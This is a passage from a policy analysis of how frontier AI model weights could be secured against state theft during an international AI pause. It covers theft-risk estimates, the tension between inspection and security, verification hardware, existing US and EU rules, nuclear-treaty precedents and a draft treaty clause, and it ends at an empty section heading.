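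Published weights also cannot be recalled, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks from them as irreversible. If an agreement required SL5 but left publication unregulated, one company could make another's years of spending on security pointless by releasing comparable weights. A pause that depends on secure weights therefore also has to restrict the publication of comparable ones, including those of models that developers had finished but not released when the pause began.

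A rival can narrow the gap without stealing weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a leading one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were doing this to leading American models. As long as distillation is easy, a rival gains less from stealing weights. A pause changes this, because distillation requires training a new model, which limits on training can cover. Stolen weights work without further training, so a pause that blocks distillation makes theft more attractive.

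### Why a pause makes stolen weights more valuable

According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for ordinary times if the American lead is only about six months, but it could be right for a theft during a pause.

Suppose a rival is 6.5 months behind and steals the leader's best model. If both sides keep developing, the stolen model's lead over the rival's own models will shrink each month and disappear after 6.5 months. If the theft instead happens just as both sides begin a ten-year pause, the rival's own models stop improving, so the stolen one stays 6.5 months ahead for all 120 months, about 18 times as long. Multiplying the average lead by the number of months it lasts gives 21 in the first case and 780 in the second, or about 37 times as much.

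The owner also cannot make the stolen model obsolete by training a better one. The stolen model is worth more the better the pause holds back research. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the stolen model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the pause permits approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could legally train an equally capable model after about 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates, or a little over one year at the fastest. The stolen copy would then have lost its special value, but the pause would also have failed to keep that capability from spreading.

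A longer-lasting advantage can also attract a different kind of attacker. A state might not spend years and a billion dollars on one operation to gain a six-month advantage, but it could well do so to gain a ten-year one. The same model's weights may therefore need SL5 once a pause begins, even if they needed only SL4 before it.

However, a pause also gives software makers time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare, so a model that is dangerous mainly for its hacking skills should gradually become less harmful. A model valuable for AI research would not lose its value this way.

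### The risk over ten years

RAND does not define SL5 by a probability over a number of years, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. Any calculation therefore has to assume a rate of theft.

Suppose that SL5 gives a store of weights an 80 to 90 per cent chance of resisting a top-priority effort for two years. Some of RAND's specialists would find this too optimistic. If the risk is the same in every two-year period and each period is independent of the others, then

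chance of at least one theft = 1 − s^(n × t ÷ 2),

where s is the chance that one store holds out for two years, n is the number of stores, and t is the number of years. For one store over ten years, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent at best and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent at worst.

The table applies the formula to pauses of different lengths. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last a couple of years before another country caught up. They think a global halt might have to continue for decades.

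| Length of protection | One store | Three stores |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (American pause) | 3–5% | 8–15% |
| 2 years (pact between two states) | 10–20% | 27–49% |
| 10 years | 41–67% | 79–96% |
| 20 years (global halt) | 65–89% | 96% to over 99% |

The three stores could be three companies with equally dangerous models, or three sites that hold the same model. A developer may have more stores than it realises, since training leaves many copies behind. The calculation assumes that every store faces its own top-priority operation. An agency can run only a handful of these at once, so the figures for three stores may be too high.

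Correlated risks lower the chance of at least one theft. If all three stores rely on the same chips and software, one flaw may expose all of them. In the extreme case, the ten-year risk for three stores falls to that for one, 41 to 67 per cent, but a successful thief gets the contents of all three. Risks can also be correlated over time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a store has a basic flaw, which an attacker would find within two years, and that a store without the flaw is never breached. The risk would then be 10 per cent after two years and the same after ten.

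Changes in attack and defence matter about as much. If better defences halve the risk in each new two-year period, the ten-year risk falls to 18–34 per cent for one store and 45–71 per cent for three. If the risk instead grows by five percentage points each period, one store has a 68–84 per cent chance of losing its weights within the decade. A pause might favour the defenders, because it would also hold back the AI models that attackers could use. But guards and engineers may become careless after years without an incident.

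To keep the ten-year risk to 10 per cent, the risk over each two-year period could be no more than about 2 per cent for a single store, or about 0.7 per cent for each of three stores. The assumed range for SL5 is 10 to 20 per cent. Reducing the number of stores is therefore one of the most useful things a developer can do, and is probably easier than making each store many times safer.

### The level for each kind of proposal

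Domestic reporting thresholds do not need SL4 or SL5, and neither does a halt that begins early enough. The levels below follow from the answers to the four questions and apply only if comparable weights are not public. Once such weights are public, protecting the secret model no longer helps the agreement.

| Proposal | Dangerous model exists? | Likely thief | How long | Level needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
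| Domestic reporting threshold | Possibly | Criminals, insiders or foreign states | Until public models catch up | None for the rule to work; the model's risks may justify SL3 or more | A theft does not make the developer's report false |
| One-sided pause | Yes, if the rival's models are worse | The rival state | About six months | SL4, or SL5 if the model could automate AI research | A theft ends the lead that makes the pause possible, but the lead would soon end anyway |
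| Two-state pause | Yes, if one side is ahead | The other party, or a third state | Years | SL5; perhaps SL4 if the parties start level | The thief gains a lasting advantage without breaking a limit on training |
| Global halt before dangerous models exist | No | Anyone | As long as the models remain harmless | SL2 or SL3 | The stolen model is one that the parties would let people use |
| Global halt after dangerous models exist | Yes | Any capable state, and later terrorist groups | Decades | SL5, plus controls on inference | One copy is enough for a catastrophe, and SL5 will probably not hold for that long |

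A reporting threshold needs the least security because it regulates the developer's conduct. The regulator still knows who trained the model and what tests it passed, even if a foreign agency steals a copy. Barnett likewise notes that thorough monitoring of training is less relevant to rules based on legal liability or on companies' safety reports. The stolen copy may still endanger the public, which is a reason to protect the weights under some other law. The threshold would need SL5 only if a government relied on its country's lead in AI to regulate without an international agreement.

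SL4 is judged enough for a one-sided pause because the pause is short. An operation that takes years to prepare is unlikely to start and succeed within six months, although a foreign agency may already have been inside the company when the pause began. If the model could automate AI research, SL5 is justified even for so short a time, because a thief could use the model to pull ahead while the owner's development is paused.

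If two states start with equally capable models, the main danger is theft by a third state that is further behind. Most such states have weaker intelligence services than the United States or China, so SL4 might stop them. But the United States and China would not have started level in late 2026, because American models were about six months ahead.

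## Would inspection make weights easier to steal, and would strong security blind the inspectors?

A pause between the United States and China would probably need both SL5 and inspections, so each state would have to keep the other's intelligence service away from its weights while letting the other's inspectors into the buildings that hold them. Scher and colleagues list the possible leak of sensitive information through verification as one of the drawbacks of their own draft treaty. Strong security would also make verification harder, because states check on each other partly by spying, and the defences that prevent theft also block spying.

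### What inspectors could take

Under the draft treaty, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved it in writing. The developer shows the treaty's technical staff all its training code and data. During the run, those staff can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. They also pass information about declared runs to both governments.

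Runs of this size are too small to produce the most dangerous models, so their checkpoints would not be the main target for a rival's spies. The larger models that predate the treaty face a different risk, because they run in declared data centres under continuous monitoring, and the verifier may re-run some of the declared work to check the operator's log.

Checking training or inference by re-running it requires the weights themselves. Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier can check a training run by picking two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeating the training between them and comparing the result with the later checkpoint. To check inference, the verifier runs a sample of the recorded prompts again. In both cases, the checking machine holds a full copy of the model, along with training data or users' prompts.

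If a verifier kept its own copy of the weights, thieves would have a second target. Even if the verifier guarded its copy as well as the owner does, the chance of at least one theft in ten years, estimated earlier at 41 to 67 per cent for one store at SL5, would rise to between 65 and 89 per cent.

Monitoring devices are another security risk, because a power meter, or a network tap that copies the traffic between chips, could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotaging the chips.

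### Letting out only a verdict

The draft treaty bans taking storage devices or data out of a training facility. This protects weights well, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers, but it protects code much less, because an expert who spends an afternoon reading a training program can remember how it works. The draft limits what the expert could learn by allowing monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. The code should therefore contain few new ideas, though its engineering details could still help a competitor.

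Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" for re-running work, which both sides secure. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, because it would not trust results from the other side's machines. The model's owner controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and unauthorised cables, supervises the operators and checks people as they leave. The cluster can receive a lot of data but send out very little. A guard might still take a bribe, but the owner already runs that risk in its own data centres.

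If the cluster returns only "pass" or "fail", each test releases at most one bit. A verifier who ran 1,000 tests a day and rigged every one to reveal part of the weights would need about 22 million years to extract a one-terabyte model. When the owner knows what the verdict should be, it can also check that the output contains nothing else.

The protection weakens quickly once inspectors need more than a verdict. People who design new tests as they go want to see intermediate results. At the same 1,000 tests a day, one megabyte per test would be enough to leak the whole model in under three years. Baker and colleagues suggest that volunteers could do this work in physical isolation. AI agents are another option, since the owner could erase their memory afterwards, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

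Even limiting an inspection's output to bare verdicts protects training methods less well than it protects weights, because a method can be described in much less data. At 1,000 bits a day, a ten-kilobyte description of a training technique could leak out in 80 days.

Where to put the cluster is a harder problem. Under RAND's example limit for SL5, a developer would need 20 months to send one checkpoint of a one-terabyte model to a cluster elsewhere. The cluster would therefore have to be inside the protected site, with a rival's computers installed next to the weights. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

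Meters and taps are simpler to check than whole computers. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open design and examine it together. The owner would then scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically restrict what they can send. Without an internet connection, the devices could not easily send data to their makers, and nobody could easily send a sabotage command to thousands of them at once. Inspectors would read the logs on site with an escort, as nuclear inspectors do.

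States have also limited exposure by keeping inspectors outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving former missile factories, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Inspectors outside a data centre would similarly record its power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think this would give some clues, but too few to rule out forbidden work. Their draft allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and less on foreign visitors. If no available method gives enough assurance, the operator must turn the chips off. Inspectors can confirm that chips are off without access to the weights, but the shutdown also prevents the owner from using the chips for lawful work.

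### Spying as a form of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check every part of an agreement. One is national intelligence, which draws on human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations. Its main advantage is that it may work without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

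The draft treaty depends on espionage too. It counts cyber methods among national technical means and has the United States and China verify compliance in parallel. Scher and colleagues designed this arrangement with the aim of "not at all hampering pre-existing efforts at intelligence gathering". A duty to reach SL5 would deliberately hamper those efforts. Deterrence by sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, relies on spying even more, because a state has to know about a project before it can threaten it.

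Baker and colleagues mention only briefly that better AI security might make cyber intelligence less useful for verification, but the loss could be large. An agency that breaks into a developer's network to see what its chips are doing has to get past many of the same defences as a thief, and the developer cannot strengthen those defences against thieves alone.

A limit on outgoing data, however, can stop theft of the weights while interfering relatively little with espionage that needs less data. One that would hold back the weights for years would let a short training log through in minutes.

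Other measures at SL4 and SL5 would do more harm. The table pairs some of them with cooperative checks that could replace espionage.

| Security measure | What a rival's spies lose | What an agreement could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Records of what the chips are doing | Declared workloads, some of which a verifier re-runs |
| Shielding against radio signals | Stray signals from the machines | Jointly vetted meters inside the shield |
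| Encryption of traffic between chips | Readable traffic | Decryption keys on chips that the owner supervises |
| Strict vetting, with few people near the weights | Human sources | Regular private interviews with staff |

Encryption would obstruct inspectors as well as spies. Inspectors can use a network tap only if the traffic is unencrypted or they have the key. Baker and colleagues suggest confining the keys to supervised chips if the hardware allows it. Otherwise, the data centre could leave confidential computing switched off during normal operation. But confidential computing is one of the measures RAND wants at SL4, so a verifier that insisted on turning it off would lower the site's security.

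### Sealing the weights and leaving the rest visible

A state can judge how much training a rival could do without seeing the rival's weights, because satellite images and purchase records can reveal large chip clusters. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership much less sensitive than chip use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A country could therefore protect its weights at SL5 while other states still had a fairly clear view of its chips.

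According to Scher and colleagues, several American-Soviet agreements, including SALT I and START I, forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. These were mainly satellites and listening stations, which observe from outside. A similar rule for AI could forbid states from disguising data centres or hiding their power supply, but it could hardly protect cyber operations, because every firewall interferes with them.

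Seeing the chips does not reveal what they are computing. Under SL5, a rival would have to learn that from declarations, meters and re-run workloads instead of from its spies. These may be an acceptable substitute for spying when verifying a limit on training, provided the owner lets the verifiers in.

A secret copy of a model is much harder to detect from outside. It can run on 16 chips, which give no clear outward sign, so the evidence would have to come mostly from people. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office near their workplace that the verifier has secured. All visits would be the same length, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. Employees would compare the company's declarations with what they know, on a computer whose screen neither side's representative could see.

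Foreign officials could also use a private meeting to recruit an employee as a spy, which the staff rules at SL4 are meant to prevent. The two sides could agree beforehand which questions are allowed, and employees could report improper pressure to their employer. Neither measure would stop an employee who had decided to accept a bribe.

RAND's advice that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights would limit the danger. Large AI projects employ many more people than that. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. A verifier could interview staff who cannot copy the weights. Many of them would probably notice a large secret training run, but they probably would not notice a secret copy of the weights. The people most likely to know about a secret copy are the few who can copy the weights, and the owner has the most reason to keep them away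 from foreign officials.

Strong security also gives a cheating state a respectable excuse for secrecy. A government hiding a violation would use a small, closely vetted and watched group, just as it would to protect valuable weights. Automation will make such groups easier to form, because developing or running a model will take fewer people.

Strong security weakens deterrence more than it weakens a limit on training. A rival has to know how close a project is to superintelligence to threaten it in time, and counting chips gives only a rough idea. A breakthrough in algorithms would not change the building or its power supply. If security kept the rival from seeing inside, it might act too late or attack a harmless project out of fear. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to accept inspections to avoid such attacks. If they are right, a state that improves its security has more reason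 to invite inspectors, and one that reaches SL5 while refusing them may look more dangerous than before.

### Equipment that serves both purposes

The simplest way to improve both security and verification is to use fewer sites and declare all of them. Under the MIRI draft, states would move chips into fewer monitored facilities on request, and inspectors might have to be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Each site that closes is one less place to inspect and, if it held weights, one less to guard. Fewer sites are also easier to disable. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it discourages cheating, but a government that fears an unprovoked attack may disagree.

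Limits on data flow also help both to rule out large-scale training and to stop weight theft. Ruling out training requires limits on links between groups of chips, while stopping theft requires limits of very different strictness on links out of the site.

A data centre that had passed the training check would still need a much tighter limit on the data leaving it to protect model weights. Suppose the weights of Llama 3.1 405B were secret. They take up 405 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a limit that permits inference has to allow each group of 128 chips 85 kilobytes per second. At this rate, one group could send out the weights in 55 days, and 100 groups together could do it in about 13 hours. RAND's SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the weights a year would allow only 0.64 kilobytes per second for the whole site.

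*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the most ambitious design. An AI chip and its memory sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, through which all data must pass. The guarantee processor can encrypt weights before they leave, so that only particular other devices can decrypt them. It can also combine records from many devices into one signed statement, for example that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs its statements.

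A government could use such devices to let a rival run a model privately without letting it copy or alter the weights. This would weaken one motive for theft, but a state that wanted to study or modify the model would still have reason to steal it.

If one device does both jobs, a single flaw could let a thief extract the weights and let a cheat forge the statements. The design might also require software updates about every three months, and anyone who could sign a malicious update might control every device that installed it. To reduce these risks, the proposal includes a fully open design, a supply chain that all parties can monitor and, if they wish, a rule that several states must approve any change.

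Current hardware gives little reason for confidence. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's technology for confidential computing and for checking that a chip has started safely. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for separate devices that engineers can add to existing chips.

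| Measure | Benefit for security | Benefit for verification | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, declared sites | Fewer copies to guard | Fewer places to inspect | Possible now; the MIRI draft allows 120 days |
| Cameras and tamper-evident seals | Reveal intruders | Reveal the removal of chips | Routine at nuclear sites |
| Limits on data flow | Slow the copying of weights | Rule out large training runs | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
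| Network taps | Could encrypt traffic between servers | Show whether traffic fits the declared work | Nobody had a complete method of analysis in 2025 |
| Jointly secured clusters | Keep re-run models in a guarded room | Check operators' logs | Still to be built in 2025 |
| Guarantee processors | Encrypt weights before they leave | Sign statements about training | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate |
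| Security features inside AI chips | Protect data in use | Sign records of workloads | Two to five years of development, then production |

The unfinished items include those that would let a verifier check a sealed site without learning much else. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, but a pilot between willing partners is weak evidence of how the technology would withstand a hostile state. Scale is also a problem, because precise monitoring might need one sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices. One for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

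Funding has been small by comparison. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on guarantee processors and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for governance mechanisms in hardware.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues still expected chip features that could withstand capable states to take two to five years to develop. That estimate came from an earlier study, and they knew of no significant progress since. They thought that adding the features to existing chips might then take another one to two years, while producing new chips might take four. These estimates imply a date between late 2028 and late 2032 for modified chips, and between late 2031 and late 2034 for new ones. The SL5 Task Force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, a state may be able to secure its weights several years before verifiers can rely on its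 chips to show how they are being used. Until then, verifiers would need more physical access to make up for the missing technology, at sites whose security depends on keeping outsiders away.

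## How could a security duty be written, checked and enforced?

California, New York and the European Union already have rules on protecting weights, but none of them requires SL4 or SL5. California and New York let each developer decide how strong its protection should be.

### Rules that already exist

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later training by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. Part of the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights" against changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders.

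The law does not specify how good that security must be. A company complies if it promises SL2 and delivers it, but faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it promises SL4 and delivers SL3, which gives it a reason to promise little. The company may also remove security details from the published version, making a broken promise harder for outsiders to notice. Some employees could notice, and the law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the state's Attorney General.

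Developers must report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer would not have to report it. Developers with less revenue have the same reporting duty, but they don't need a framework, and the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

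New York's RAISE Act originally went further. An earlier text gave developers 72 hours to report an unauthorised disclosure of weights that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

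The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same wording on weights as California's law. It keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, but a theft again has to be reported only if someone dies or is injured. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will be able to add reporting requirements by regulation, and might restore the duty to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

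The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". They can follow a code of practice or meet the requirement another way (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Companies that sign the code must specify which kinds of attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*). The code describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.

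That is very close to the attacker RAND uses to define SL3. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has a hundred times as many experts and about a thousand times the budget. A signatory must also plan for any other attacker it expects, which could include a state, but the company decides which attackers to expect.

The code's measures include encryption, background checks, limits on how fast data can leave, and a register of every device that stores the weights. Before selling a model, the company has to explain to the EU's AI Office how these measures meet its goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's report. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are public. Signatories must report a theft of weights within five days of learning of it or having good reason to suspect it, even if no one has been hurt.

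In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to demand information and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

| Rule | Minimum attacker | When a theft must be reported | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
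| SB 53 | None stated | 15 days after discovery, if it caused death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | None stated | 72 hours, if it caused death or injury | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | Insiders and well-equipped criminals | 5 days, including suspected thefts | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The United States also tried to control weights through export law. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to the rule's abstract in the Federal Register. The control also covered some weights produced abroad (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. Before that deadline, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues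 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

An export licensing rule could have prevented a company from placing copies of model weights in badly protected foreign data centres. It could affect theft only through the security it required of the owner, because thieves would not apply for a licence.

### How states guard nuclear material

The closest precedent for a treaty duty to prevent theft is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and came into force in 1987. At first, its protection standards applied only to civilian material in international transport, including storage along the way. The standards get stricter with the quantity and type of material. Two kilograms of plutonium fall into the highest category, which requires guards in close contact with armed or police support and limits access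 to people whose trustworthiness the state has checked.

States amended the convention in 2005 to cover the use, storage and transport of civilian nuclear material within a country, as well as the facilities themselves. Each party must now:

- set up a system to protect material against theft and facilities against sabotage;
- pass laws for this purpose and appoint an authority to apply them;
- be able to locate and recover stolen material quickly.

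The amendment adds twelve principles, including defence in several layers and a security culture among staff. States apply these "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and base their protection on their own current assessment of the threat. As under the EU code, the party that pays for the defences also decides which attackers they must stop. The amendment took almost eleven years to come into force because two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it.

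The convention leaves each state's own authority to check its operators and does not create an international inspectorate. The state sends copies of its laws to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but need not disclose anything that would endanger the protection of the material. A state may choose to invite an IAEA team to review its security, but the findings are confidential. After a theft, the state must, as soon as possible, inform other countries that appear to be affected. It must also treat theft as a crime, and either prosecute suspects found on its territory or extradite them.

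The IAEA's mandatory inspections instead check whether a state has diverted its own nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the material they can weigh, measure and seal. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and plans its inspections to detect a loss of that size in time. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer.

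Mandatory nuclear inspections work because inspectors can measure how much material is present. If someone removes eight kilograms, the store is eight kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original weights in place, so an inspector who counted the files would find nothing missing. Treaty drafters can therefore borrow the duty to guard from nuclear law, but the inspection system that makes the rest of nuclear control credible has no direct equivalent for weights.

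The convention also assumes that the thief is a criminal or terrorist whom all parties want to catch. No state would extradite its own intelligence officers for following its orders to steal a rival's model.

### Four duties and what a checker could see

A treaty could require states to protect their own weights, refrain from obtaining or using stolen ones, report suspected thefts, and submit to security tests. These duties produce different kinds of evidence.

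| Duty | What a checker could observe | Who might check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect one's own weights | Buildings, network links, access rules, registers of copies | The host state, with foreign observers for the physical measures | Unknown software flaws, undeclared copies |
| Do not obtain or use stolen weights | Models on declared chips that match no declared training run | A joint body working in a secured room | Small clusters and stored copies |
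| Report a suspected theft | The report, and later the logs and staff behind it | A treaty body that keeps reports confidential | Thefts that the owner has not noticed or has concealed |
| Submit to security tests | Whether testers got a file out | The host state's agencies, with testers from a third state | Attacks that the testers did not know or did not try |

A duty to protect weights is the easiest to write and, in part, to observe. A checker can see whether a network is isolated without learning anything about the model. A state can also breach this duty before any theft occurs, so penalties can come in time to be useful. However, developers may carry out every measure on a list and still not be secure. The EU code allows a company to replace most listed measures with others that achieve the same purpose, which is sensible for companies with unusual systems but makes the checker's judgement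 harder.

It is also unclear who would want to enforce this duty between two rivals. If an American company guards its weights badly, China is the country most likely to benefit, so it has little reason to complain. China would still care about theft by a third state or a terrorist group, and about the American government making secret copies. Both countries have an interest in preventing theft by outsiders, as states do under the nuclear convention. But the United States would most want China to promise not to steal weights itself.

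That promise is very difficult to check. A verifier could compare a hash of each model on declared chips with the hashes of other parties' models, but a thief could defeat this by changing a single weight, which changes the hash completely. Comparing the weights themselves would work better, because light post-training leaves most of them close to their original values, but both models would have to be in one secured room. The verifier could also ask for evidence of the training run that produced each model, which a thief would not have. None of these checks would cover a model on 16 undeclared chips.

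Challenge inspections, like those used for chemical weapons, might help with suspicious sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons uses them to investigate alleged violations, in addition to making routine visits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A state with evidence of a stolen model at a particular site could demand such an inspection. But it would have to get that evidence first, and the other side could erase the model before the inspectors arrived.

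A reporting duty depends even more on the honesty of whoever has to report. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on voluntary information and has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the convention until defectors exposed it. Employees may also be the best source of information about concealed thefts. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, and California's law already gives some staff a protected way to report.

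California's deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company discovers it, so a company can delay or avoid reporting by investigating less. New York's deadline can also start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting by leaving an inquiry unfinished.

Reporting also has to cost less than silence. A developer that thinks only of money will conceal a theft if

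chance of discovery × penalty for concealment < cost of reporting.

Suppose reporting a theft would lead regulators to take a model out of service, at a cost of $200 million, and a concealed theft has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The penalty for concealment would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. Lowering the cost of reporting is more practical, and regulators could do so by treating a prompt report as compliance and keeping it confidential.

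### What a clean test can prove

Security tests produce the most direct evidence because someone tries to get the weight file out. Testers do not need to touch the real weights, because the developer can put a decoy file of random numbers, of the same size, in the same storage under the same protection. The testers succeed if they extract some of those numbers.

Failing a security test is convincing evidence of inadequate security, but passing one is much weaker evidence that security is adequate. If serious attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, ten unsuccessful ones let a checker be 95 per cent confident only that each attempt's chance of success is below 26 per cent. By the earlier estimate, a single store would need a risk of no more than about 2 per cent in each two-year period to keep its ten-year risk to 10 per cent. If one test resembled one top-priority state operation,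 showing this with the same confidence would take about 150 tests without a breach, or 37 years at the quarterly pace that Nevo proposes.

RAND wants testers to have the full design and an employee's login, which many thieves would lack at the start. But nobody will spend a billion dollars and several years on one test, as the most capable attackers might on a theft. Tests are therefore a good way to find developers below SL4, but they are poor evidence that a developer has reached SL5.

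The best testers work for a government that its rival would not trust to test fairly. An American agency knows more about state attacks than any company does, but China would suspect it of going easy on an American developer. The agency might also find a flaw and keep it secret for use in its own operations. Chinese testers would have a strong reason to try hard, but the United States could not let them practise breaking in. Testers from a third state would be less skilled but more acceptable to both sides. A large bonus each time they extracted the decoy would give them a reason to try hard.

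### Why fines for theft do little

A law might instead fine a developer whenever someone steals its weights, and leave the choice of defences to the company. The fine would have an effect only if the authorities learned of the theft, and state intruders often go unnoticed for years. The expected cost to the developer each year is

chance of theft × chance that it comes to light × fine.

Suppose both chances are 10 per cent and the fine is $3 million, New York's maximum for a repeated violation. The expected fine is then $30,000 a year. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a security team of about 100 people, who would cost $30 million a year at $300,000 each. Even if that team eliminated the risk of theft, hiring it would save the company money only if the fine exceeded $3 billion. A fine that large might bankrupt a smaller developer, which could then no longer pay for security.

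A fine for theft also punishes the companies that watch their networks most carefully, because they find more intrusions. A developer with poor logs may never learn that its model was stolen. This is a strong reason to penalize things that an inspector can see without knowing of a theft, such as a failed test, a missing log or an undeclared copy.

The American state laws partly do this, since a company can be liable for ignoring its own framework even if nothing has been stolen. But they don't set a minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce binding standards, which would fill that gap, though only in the United States.

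### A model clause

The MIRI draft treaty has a Technical Body that could administer a security duty, but no article that creates one. A clause for a pause, written to fit that draft, might read:

1. This Article applies to the weights of every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and of any smaller model that the Technical Body lists as dangerous. It covers all copies, including checkpoints and compressed versions. It no longer applies once published weights match the model in every ability listed in Annex A.
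2. From the date in Annex B, each Party shall ensure that every holder under its jurisdiction, including its own agencies, protects these weights at Security Level 5 and declares every copy. No Party shall obtain, keep or use another Party's weights without permission.
3. Every six months, testers from the host state and from a third state acceptable to all Parties shall try to copy a decoy from the protected storage. The holder fails if they remove more than 1 per cent of it.
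4. A Party shall inform the Technical Body within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that someone has accessed or copied weights without authority, whether or not harm has followed. A prompt report is not a breach.
5. A holder that fails a test shall disconnect the weights from all outside networks within 24 hours and search its records for earlier intrusions. It may reconnect them after passing a new test. If the holder does not disconnect them, its government shall do so.

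The training threshold in the first paragraph is only a filter. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in proposals for international agreements, and argue that they help identify models that may need attention. A low threshold covers many harmless models, but the exception for published equivalents removes most of them. The exception refers to particular abilities because a public model that is better on average may still be worse at designing a pathogen.

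Annex B would need to say more than "Security Level 5", because neither RAND's benchmarks nor the draft SL5 standard fixes every value a tester would need. The Parties would have to agree on the missing values, who approves exceptions and how to update the annex as attacks improve. They would also have to choose a realistic date, because Thiergart and colleagues expect preparation to take years.

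The second paragraph covers government agencies because a state might otherwise comply with the clause at its companies but keep a poorly guarded copy at a military laboratory. It also makes an undeclared copy a breach, so a checker who finds one does not have to prove how it got there.

The 1 per cent limit in the third paragraph is a compromise. If the limit were zero, a developer would fail over a few stray bytes that are useless to a thief. A limit of 10 per cent might allow a thief to take everything they need, since the useful part of a model may be no more than a tenth of the file.

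### A failed test during a pause

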